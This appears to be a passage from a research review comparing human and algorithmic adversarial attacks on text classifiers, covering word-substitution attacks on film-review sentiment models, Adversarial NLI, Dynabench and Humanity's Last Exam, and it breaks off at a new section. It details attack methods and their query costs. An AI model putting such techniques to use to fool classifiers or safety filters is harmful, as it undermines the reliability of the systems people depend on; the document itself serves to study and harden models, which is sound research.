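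Ordinary human edits may produce valid adversarial examples more often than synonym swaps do. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests reading-comprehension models on passages with natural edits, such as copy-editing. Two annotators checked 210 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer from correct to wrong, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 86% of the cases valid.

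Some researchers now use language models as judges. In 2026, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess film reviews altered by five hard-label attacks on BERT. Depending on the attack, it gave 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. It judged only 28% to 38% of the altered reviews fluent. The researchers also used human evaluators, a sensible precaution because altered text might also mislead the language model judging it.

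## People and algorithms attack the same film reviews

The faults readers find in machine-made examples could mean that the algorithms are clumsy, or that hardly anyone could do the task well. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) investigated this by having people and four algorithms attack the same film reviews. The target model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so the results concern models of the BERT generation. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on film reviews, but one of the researchers took part in a similar 2026 contest between people and a large language model.

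### The experiment

Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers did three practice tasks before the main task, with four reviews in each.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a review that the model labels with a given sentiment | 90% |
| Write a review that the model misclassifies | 80% |
| Replace words in an existing review until the model misclassifies it | 86% |
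| The same, while preserving meaning and grammar | 49% |

In the last two tasks, workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each round of changes, the interface showed the model's new prediction and confidence. It also coloured the words by saliency, measured by replacing each word with an unknown-word marker. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review. Mozes and colleagues kept the first version that changed the model's answer or, if none did, the version that most reduced its confidence in the correct label. They lost two submissions to technical errors, which left 170 reviews from the final task.

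They then attacked the same 170 reviews with TextFooler, the faster version of the genetic attack, BAE (replacement only) and SememePSO, using TextAttack's default settings. A new group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the resulting texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated how natural the texts were. Each text had three or four raters. A text counted as positive if its average sentiment rating was above 3 and negative if below. The researchers left out 80 texts that averaged exactly 3.

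### How many of the successes were valid

The fourth column below multiplies the two before it. It is approximate because of the texts that the researchers left out.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
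| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People did worst on valid success, even though they beat two of the algorithms on raw success. Mozes and colleagues still conclude that people produce examples of similar quality to those from the best attacks, with far fewer queries. They acknowledge that people preserved sentiment less well. But they compared naturalness only among the examples that kept their sentiment, which excluded 42% of the human successes and only 7% of TextFooler's.

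People's successful changes moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with at most 0.47 for any algorithm. The live feedback may have encouraged these larger shifts, because the easiest way to lower a model's confidence that a review is negative is to make the review less negative, and the interface didn't prevent that. The algorithms had to choose from a list of candidates, and most also had to pass a similarity check.

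Academic researchers with NLP experience also did the task and succeeded less often than the crowdworkers. Mozes and colleagues report no figures for this group and don't say how many of its examples were valid. The researchers may have succeeded less often because they followed the rules more strictly.

One review in the study recommends a film to people who have trouble sleeping and calls it "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". All the attackers except the genetic attack turned the model's answer from negative to positive. TextFooler did so by changing only one word, "dullest", to "neatest". SememePSO changed it to "deepest", and BAE changed it to "liest", which isn't a word. The human attacker changed seven words, including "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". The genetic attack failed after changing 14 words but not "dullest". One of its changes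 turned "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie".

Raters thought all five versions were still clearly negative. In TextFooler's version, "neatest" reverses the meaning of its sentence, but the review still got the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, because the rest of it says the film will send you to sleep. A long review can therefore keep its label even if one sentence no longer means the same thing.

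### Naturalness and grammar

The first two columns show how far the average naturalness rating fell below the original's on the five-point scale. They cover only texts that kept their sentiment. The last column shows how often the grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

| Attacker | Fall in naturalness, successes | Fall in naturalness, failures | Texts with more grammar errors |
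|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.14 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | −0.16 | 0.55 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 0.20 | 1.30 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 2.67 (one text) | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 0.17 | – | 22.4% |

Among successful attacks, the human-written examples did not differ significantly in quality from those of any algorithm. But only about 48 human examples were both successful and valid, too few to show that the quality was equal. The data are compatible with anything from a very large advantage for the genetic attack over people to a slight disadvantage. The only significant difference involving people was among failed attacks, where BAE's texts had become much less natural than the human-written ones.

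BAE's grammar results are probably due to word fragments like "liest". BERT splits rare words into pieces, and its guesses for a gap can include those pieces. According to notes in TextAttack's code, BAE's inventors meant to discard the pieces and keep only whole words, but the examples show that some pieces got through in this experiment.

### Counting the queries

The claim that people are more efficient rests on the 10.9 queries they needed per valid success. Mozes and colleagues state in a footnote that this figure excludes the queries used for the saliency colouring. Colouring a review takes one query per word, or about 215 for an IMDB review of average length. TextFooler and BAE also query the model once per word to rank the words, but their totals include those queries.

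The average also excludes queries used in failed attempts. Dividing the average number of queries per review, successful or not, by the valid success rate gives an estimate of the number of queries per valid example. The estimates assume that valid and invalid examples needed similar numbers of queries.

| Attacker | Estimated queries per valid example |
|---|---|
| People, without the colouring | 50 |
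| People, with each review coloured once | 810 |
| TextFooler | 570 |
| BAE | 1,060 |
| Genetic attack | 19,300 |
| SememePSO | 172,000 |

By this count, people were less efficient than TextFooler. They would have seemed far less efficient if the interface had recalculated the colours after every change. However, they may not have needed the colours, but no group did the task without them to test this.

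People also spent a long time on the final task, averaging 111 minutes for its four reviews, or nearly 100 minutes per valid example. These times varied greatly between workers and include the rounds they had to submit after succeeding, so the true working time was probably shorter.

There was also no reason for the algorithms to use fewer queries. Mozes and colleagues recognize that the unequal limits make the success rates hard to compare, since nobody can try thousands of versions of a review by hand. They suggest limiting the algorithms to the same number of attempts as people. With 11 queries, TextFooler couldn't finish ranking the words of a typical IMDB review.

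The query limit also affects results between these extremes. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that genetic and particle-swarm attacks on BERT's classification of IMDB reviews did far worse than newer attacks when limited to 2,000 queries. With 1,000 queries per review, the attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) found at least 200 more adversarial examples in a set of 500 IMDB reviews than the best existing attack.

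Some algorithms now need about as few queries as people do, at least against weaker models. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the A2T attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 44.3%, averaging 16 queries. BAE cut it to 27.6% with an average of 59 queries. The texts were probably much shorter than the IMDB reviews in the 2021 experiment, since BAE needed five times as many queries there.

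Other attacks use fewer queries by assessing a candidate text before running the target model on it. The hard-label attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2026 starts with an altered text that already fools the model, then repeatedly proposes replacing one of the changed words with another synonym. It scores each proposal on similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far, and usually rejects low-scoring proposals without a query.

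### How people chose their words

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyses the words that people and algorithms replaced in the 2021 experiment. It covers only the texts that kept their sentiment, including failed attacks.

| Attacker | How much rarer the new words were | Effect size | Distance in meaning | Replaced words that carry sentiment | New words that carry sentiment |
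|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 times | 0.2 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Genetic attack | 4.5 times | 0.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 7 times | 0.5 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| TextFooler | 12 times | 0.8 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| SememePSO | 11 times | 0.8 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |

The first column shows average differences in log word frequency, converted to ratios. The effect size is the average difference divided by the spread of the data, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All the attackers tended to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but people did this much less than the algorithms. They probably chose words they would use themselves, while an algorithm treats every word on its list as equally usable.

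The distance in meaning between an old word and its replacement is 1 minus the cosine between their embeddings. People's replacements were closer to the original words than those of every algorithm except the genetic attack, which picks near neighbours in embeddings of the same kind. TextFooler also picks near neighbours in such embeddings, but its average distance of 0.57 is odd because TextAttack's version should reject any word further away than 0.5. The analysis may have used a slightly different set of embeddings.

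A small distance between two words doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. The largest changes in sentiment that people made included replacing "bad" with "great", "love" with "hate" and "excellent" with "horrible". Raters thought the reviews with these changes had kept their overall sentiment, so the discarded human examples may well contain more of them.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people target sentiment words more than the algorithms do, but the evidence is fairly weak. Compared with people, only BAE had a significantly lower share of sentiment words among the words it replaced, and SememePSO's share was almost the same as people's. People and algorithms differed more in the new words they chose. BAE in particular usually replaced a sentiment word with one that had no sentiment.

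People concentrated their changes at the beginnings and ends of reviews, as TextFooler and SememePSO did, perhaps because readers pay more attention to those parts. But changes there affected the model's confidence no more than changes in the middle. Confidence fell most in the first few rounds and fell little after the sixth.

The saliency colouring seems to have had little influence. The correlation between a word's saliency and the round in which people replaced it was −0.05, whereas it would have been strongly negative if they had started with the most salient words. Reviews in which people had replaced more salient words were somewhat more likely to fool the model, with a correlation of 0.26. In individual rounds, the correlation between saliency and the drop in confidence was 0.12. These correlations imply that saliency accounts for about 7% of the variation in success and 1% of the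 variation in the drop in confidence.

Mozes and colleagues see some support here for using saliency in automated attacks, but they can't tell whether workers looked at the colours, which they could switch off. A salient word is also useless to an attacker who can't think of a good replacement for it.

### Why BAE does better here than in the 378-person study

BAE's examples kept their sentiment in 82% of cases in the 2021 experiment. Two years later, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers labeled only 55.4% of them correctly. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. The other three attacks in both studies help explain it.

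| Attack | Mozes and colleagues, 2021 | Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 86% | 84.2% |
| SememePSO | 82% | 63.5% |
| BAE | 82% | 55.4% |

The main reason is probably the length of the texts. IMDB reviews average about 215 words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used no text longer than 50 words. In the 2021 experiment, BAE changed only 4% of the words in its valid successes, which leaves most of the opinions in a long review intact. In a one-sentence review, the changed word may be the only one that expresses an opinion.

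This matters most for attacks that often pick words with a different meaning. TextFooler and the genetic attack use word embeddings that place antonyms far apart, and their results vary little between studies. BAE accepts any word that fits the gap, and in the 2021 experiment it replaced both "bad" and "ridiculous" with "good". SememePSO changed "amazing" to "terrible".

BAE tends to replace sentiment words with neutral ones, which would also affect short texts differently. Readers can usually judge a long review without one of its adjectives, but a short review may contain no other clue to its sentiment. If they guess, they will be right half the time, which is close to BAE's 55.4%.

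BAE's similarity check may make this worse. In TextAttack's version, the check covers a 15-word window around each change and skips texts shorter than 15 words. It therefore applied to nearly every IMDB review, but not to the shortest reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

The studies also scored sentiment differently. In 2021, the researchers averaged several ratings and left out texts that scored exactly 3, where a review with no remaining sentiment would tend to fall. In 2023, each reader had to choose between "positive" and "negative". Careless answers explain much less of the gap, since correcting for readers' mistakes on unaltered texts only raises BAE's figure from 55.4% to about 57%.

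Neither study varied length alone, so this explanation is an inference. But it suggests that the 2021 figures are too favourable to use for short texts such as tweets, comments or single sentences from reviews.

### People editing an algorithm's proposals

People know what a sentence means but have little idea what will fool a neural network, and for an algorithm it is the other way round. You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore built an interface for combining them. It has four modes:

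- **Auto:** An algorithm (BAE, PWWS or TextFooler) makes the example, and the person only rates it.
- **Manual:** The person edits the text and sees the model's prediction, with no other help.
- **Select:** The algorithm picks up to five important words and lists candidate replacements for each. The person chooses from the lists or types another word.
- **Saliency:** The person edits the text freely while the interface colours the words by saliency, updating the colours after each change.

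One positive review of a road-trip film mentions "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The PWWS algorithm changed the brand name to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon", which fooled the classifier but makes no sense. A person saw that these words mattered and wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead, which also fooled the classifier and kept the review positive.

You and Lowd tested the interface on themselves, producing 532 adversarial examples from single sentences of film reviews. Unaided manual attacks succeeded least often, while the two modes that combine a person with an algorithm succeeded almost as often as the fully automatic one. The examples people worked on scored higher for grammar and plausibility. People used fewer queries than the algorithms but put in more effort, and they found the attack easier with an algorithm's help.

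This is weak evidence, because the people making the examples had designed the interface, expected it to work and rated their own results. They planned a study with about 54 participants and independent raters, but were still awaiting ethics approval when they published. The study doesn't seem to have appeared since. Wencong You's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists a later paper on a different kind of attack but no completed user study.

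Better evidence comes from a different task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. They paid contractors to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. The contractors could edit the text freely, and some had a tool that highlighted salient words. Clicking a word brought up replacements from a masked language model, starting with those that most reduced the classifier's score.

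| Target classifier | Minutes per example without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 13 |
| Retrained on earlier attacks | 44 | 26 |

The tool cut the time contractors needed by 35% to 41%, and they said the work was much more frustrating without it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the highlighting and how much from the suggested words. People seem to have made little use of saliency in the film-review experiment, so the suggestions may have mattered more. Suggestions had also helped people produce valid examples in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's tests on questions about pictures.

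These examples also needed checking by someone other than the writer. Contractors were supposed to submit a text only if they believed it described an injury, but when others labelled the first 1,492 training examples, written without the tool, they found an injury in only 46%. The figure was 84% for the tool-assisted examples in the final test set. The examples came from different stages of the project, so the tool may not be the reason for the improvement.

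### A contest with equal limits

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) set the same limit for humans and language models. The target was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which the researchers had trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. It was right 78% of the time, and the researchers used only stories that it classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

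Human participants and the language model Llama 3.3 each had up to ten attempts to rewrite a story so that the classifier changed its answer. They could rephrase the whole text, as long as they kept its meaning and approximate length. After each attempt, they received the classifier's answer and confidence.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in making invented stories seem true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
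| Success in making true stories seem invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average attempts to reach the best result | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Pfründer and colleagues had predicted that people would be more efficient, as in the 2021 experiment, but people needed 46% more attempts than the language model. The earlier advantage didn't carry over when both sides had the same limit and could rewrite whole sentences. Also, unlike the older algorithms, a language model can propose a complete, fluent rewrite without testing words one by one.

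Validity was again a weakness for people. Independent raters judged how realistically each rewrite followed from a short summary of the original story. They rated human rewrites less realistic on average than the originals, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated ones, nearly a quarter. The researchers removed none of Llama's rewrites for low ratings, though they had already excluded 52 of its 330 attacks for making the text too short. If all these exclusions count as failures, the overall success rates are roughly 40% for people and 46% for Llama.

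In the 2021 study, 58% of successful human examples kept their sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the algorithms. Pfründer and colleagues describe the study as finding the opposite, that human examples stayed valid more often than automated ones.

People's one clear advantage was that they adapted their rewriting to the goal. To make a true story seem invented, they used more words about thinking and fewer concrete details, and they did the reverse to make an invented story seem true. Llama added detail and cut words about thinking in both cases. Much of its success with invented stories came from paraphrasing alone. A request to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, made 35.4% of them seem true on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when the request stated the goal.

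## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench: people write examples from scratch

In the film-review experiments, people changed a finished text. For Adversarial NLI, a 2019 collection of NLI examples, people took an existing passage and wrote a new sentence about it that was meant to fool the model. They worked with a model in the loop, meaning they saw a live model's answers as they wrote. Dynabench later offered this kind of work on a public website. Both projects targeted models of the BERT generation, but developers now also build tests from questions that frontier models (the most capable of their time) get wrong.

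### How a round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each round had the same steps:

1. A writer receives a passage of a few sentences and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The writer composes a sentence, called the hypothesis, that deserves this label given the passage.
3. The target model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
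4. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in Round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model errs, the writer explains why it might have done so.
5. Two other people check the label. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie. The researchers discard the example if the writer and the checkers still can't agree.
6. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and start another round with new passages.

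This cycle is called dynamic adversarial data collection. The test sets contain only model errors that the checkers confirmed, while the training sets also include attempts that failed to fool the model.

One passage in Round 3 describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer was given the label "definitely correct" and wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model labeled it "neither". The writer explained that people chanting a name must believe they know it, and suspected the model had treated the statement as ambiguous because of the word "believe". Both checkers agreed with the original label.

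| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models, retrained |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model error confirmed by checkers | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
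| Average tries (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Average seconds per verified example (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

In Rounds 2 and 3, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The error rate rose slightly in Round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

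Checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in Round 1, but only about half in the later rounds. As with paraphrase attacks, a better model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad labels account for a larger share of the apparent ones.

The times in the table probably understate the work. A confirmed error rate of 8.1% means writers wrote about 12 hypotheses for each confirmed error, twice the average number of tries. At the same pace per try, a confirmed error took about five minutes of writing in Round 1 and nine to eleven minutes in the later rounds. That is still far less than the roughly 100 minutes people needed for each valid example when they replaced words in film reviews.

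A linguist sorted 500 examples from each round by the reasoning they required. More than half depended on outside knowledge or additional facts. In Round 1, 38% of the examples involved numbers or dates, but far fewer did in Round 3, after two rounds of retraining. The linguist found only 3% to 4% of the examples ambiguous or debatable.

After training on all three rounds and several older collections, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the Round 1 test, 48.9% on Round 2 and 44.4% on Round 3. Guessing would score 33%. A version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so having the passages added less than 3 points in each of the last two rounds. Both versions may have learned clues from how people phrase their hypotheses, such as using more negation when they write contradictions.

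### Beat the AI: the same task against stronger models

The target model, its training data and some of the sources of text changed between rounds of Adversarial NLI, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stronger model. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, kept the task fixed and changed only the model. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the passage. They won if the overlap between the model's answer and theirs, measured by F1 score, was 40 or less out of 100.

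The researchers collected 12,000 winning questions against each of three models. The weakest, BiDAF, is a reading-comprehension network from before BERT.

| | BiDAF | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 score on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average minutes for up to five winning questions | 9.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
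| Questions that at least one of three checkers could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| People's F1 score on the final test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa was much better than BiDAF at ordinary questions, but workers still beat it in 44% of attempts, partly by avoiding the passage's wording. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. Workers also asked more "why", "where" and "which" questions, and fewer "when" and "how" questions.

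Questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people. The human scores in the last row fell even though the researchers had removed every test question that none of the three checkers could answer. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that hard questions are difficult to tell from poor ones. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced *Dynabench*, an open-source website where people could try to fool current models. The site shows a model's probabilities and can highlight the words that most influenced its answer. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. The first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Adversarial NLI supplied the first three rounds of the NLI task, and *Beat the AI* supplied the first round of question answering.

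The sentiment project tested whether writing from scratch is the best approach. Some workers wrote their own sentences, while others edited a sentence from a real review. The workers who edited usually made substantial changes, and their sentences were more linguistically varied than the ones people wrote from scratch.

For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. In the later rounds, the analysts created a second version of about half their entries by making the smallest edit that would reverse the correct label. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

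Kiela and colleagues report confirmed error rates of 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. They warn against comparing tasks, since the models and interfaces differed. The NLI rate probably describes only the new round. It can't apply to all 170,294 NLI examples, because 169,265 of them come from the original three rounds, which had a confirmed error rate of 9.5%.

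### What the writers found

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe using Dynabench for a workshop contest. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote 100 questions against a leading reading-comprehension model, and by their own count 45 fooled it and were scored correctly. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success.

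The writers also worked in pairs, which they found more engaging and almost as efficient as working alone. A pair took about 23 minutes per success, but that is 46 minutes of labour, nearly twice what one person needed alone. Sessions with all three writers took 74 minutes of labour per success. The writers often disagreed about what would fool the model, and the slow pace tired them.

The site's scoring rule also marked ten answers correct that the writers considered wrong. For example, it accepted "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the correct answer was a sequel to that film, because most of the words matched. The writers exploited the model's tendency to give short answers by asking for the "full location" of a television plot, expecting the model to leave out part of the answer.

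This strategy produced errors, but some of them reflect the scoring and the requirement for a complete phrase more than the model's understanding. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations, and suggested that such platforms also score naturalness.

Questions about names and dates rarely worked. The writers did better with questions that needed a long answer, combined "what" with "why", or drew on several parts of the passage. They also recommended asking a question the way a five-year-old would.

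### A model that suggests questions

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers a second model as an assistant. The worker highlights an answer in the passage, and the assistant suggests a question to go with it. The worker can accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggests the answer.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing which of the assistant's questions to offer the worker. The assistant could offer the questions to which it assigned the highest probability, those on which the target model had the lowest confidence, or those for which the target's answer was furthest from the expected one. A question in the last group may be faulty, but the worker can repair it.

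Workers wrote questions to fool ELECTRA-Large, which the researchers had already trained on the *Beat the AI* questions and on machine-made adversarial questions. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions it answered correctly. Checkers then reviewed every question.

| Set-up | Median seconds per question | Confirmed error rate | Minutes per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
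| No target model, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.6% | 192 |
| Target model only | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 |
| Assistant only, questions the target had failed | 55.6 | 4.0% | 29 |
| Target model and assistant, questions the target had failed | 63.9 | 6.3% | 21 |
| The same, with suggested answers | 44.2 | 9.5% | 11 |

The assistant in the third row was trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions. Even so, workers who used it fooled the target more than twice as often as workers who could see the target's answers but had no assistant. The best set-up cut the time per confirmed error by 86%. Workers in that set-up wrote less and checked and edited more, much like the contractors who used suggested words to get injuries past a story classifier.

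Success also depends heavily on effort and skill. Crowdworkers without an assistant fooled the model 1.9% of the time, while the three specialists in the Dynabench contest fooled a similar model with 45% of their questions. The specialists spent far longer on each question but still needed less time per success, about 26 minutes compared with 81 for the crowdworkers. However, nobody outside the team had yet checked the specialists' questions.

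### Whether such tests rank models fairly

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using these examples as benchmarks. They mainly argue that a test built from one model's errors gives other models higher scores for differing from that model, whether or not they are better.

Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the test keeps only the ten it gets wrong. Model B answers only 80 of the original 100 correctly, but just two of its 20 errors are among A's ten. B scores 80% on the test and A scores 0%, although A is the better model. The test leaves out the other 18 questions that B gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by training a model on different data from the model used to build the test.

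They also argue that the selection can remove whole kinds of language that the target already handles well, even if they are essential to the task. Unusual cases then make up too much of the test, and a new model that fails at the basics might go unnoticed.

The Adversarial NLI results show the ranking problem. Nie and colleagues trained both BERT and RoBERTa on two ordinary NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and tested them on each round.

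| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on ordinary text, and much higher on examples written against BERT, where BERT scores zero by design. BERT scores higher in Rounds 2 and 3, where people wrote examples against RoBERTa. Using several RoBERTa models as targets didn't prevent this, since they all shared the same pretraining.

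In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem on a larger scale by filtering existing test sets instead of paying people to write new ones. Their method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples, removes the examples that these classifiers usually get right, and repeats. They did this with 18 models on four test sets, then compared all the models' scores on the remaining examples.

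Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after the test was filtered with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filter. When the filter came from the same pretrained model as the model being tested, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Filtering also kept a larger share of the examples on which the original human labellers had disagreed, so contested labels carried more weight in the rankings.

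Some of the reshuffling may be noise, because a few answers can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. Phang and colleagues found similar signs of unfairness in Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions, but only two of their 18 models had served as targets there, so they drew no firm conclusion. They still consider adversarial tests useful if researchers evaluate many models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the model used to build it.

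Kiela and colleagues accept much of the criticism. Their main remedy is to put several models with different designs in the loop, so that no single model determines the test. The fourth round of NLI did this with two designs. They also recommend testing on all earlier rounds, ordinary test sets and naturally occurring text, which would reveal whether a model had lost basic abilities. They concede that no set of current models can represent future ones.

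They also defend the focus on hard cases, because a system in a critical role has to cope with the worst inputs as well as average ones. They note that the examples were also hard for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 not used in the collection, which did barely better than chance on Adversarial NLI when given only a few examples of the task. They consider cost a weaker objection, because a harder test may stay useful for longer. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

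The two sides disagree less about using the method to compare how hard models are to fool. Bowman and Dahl support occasional contests that measure this for several models. Dynabench's error rates are a step towards such contests, which avoid the main unfairness because every model faces examples written to fool it. The next section covers whether the examples are also good training data.

### Humanity's Last Exam

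As models improved, finding questions they couldn't answer increasingly required specialists. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that language models now score above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In January 2025, the same organisations released a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, which included only questions that leading models had failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

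According to Epoch AI, a research group, the test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Scale AI later used models with web search to identify questions that might be easy to look up. People checked those questions, removed the ones that were easy to find, and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 70% of the other 970. The filter leaves 291 sound questions and up to 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 9%. If the models answer 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to 24%. Expert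 review can reduce these errors, but it has to be more careful as models improve.

The filter also helps explain why models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly at launch, as Scale AI reported. By April 2025, the best score on the text-only questions was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025).

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Because the questions changed, these scores can't be compared exactly with those from 2025, but the progress is clearly large. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half, so the leading models are now weaker on specialist knowledge than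 on reasoning.

### Back to questions that anyone can answer

Most people couldn't answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam either. A model's wrong answer shows the limits of its expertise, but the questions aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the right answers aren't clear to an ordinary reader.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) return to simple questions. Their 544 prompts come in families of four closely related versions. They chose starting prompts that were easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and where failure by a frontier model would be surprising. In one, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

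The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a whole family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers among the 18 models tested, so most failures had little to do with the kinds of inference that Adversarial NLI examined.

Google DeepMind launched the test in November 2026 with a three-week public contest. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the contest offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find more tasks that frontier models fail.

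## Twenty rounds of adversarial writing as training data

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) found that training on one round of adversarial questions made models better at other adversarial questions but worse at most other kinds. This happened even though examples that fool a model look like ideal training data, since they show what it has yet to learn. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few and ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

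Both studies and the experiments on machine-made training data described below used BERT-era models, so the figures don't show how a large language model would respond to either kind of training.

### One round of questions

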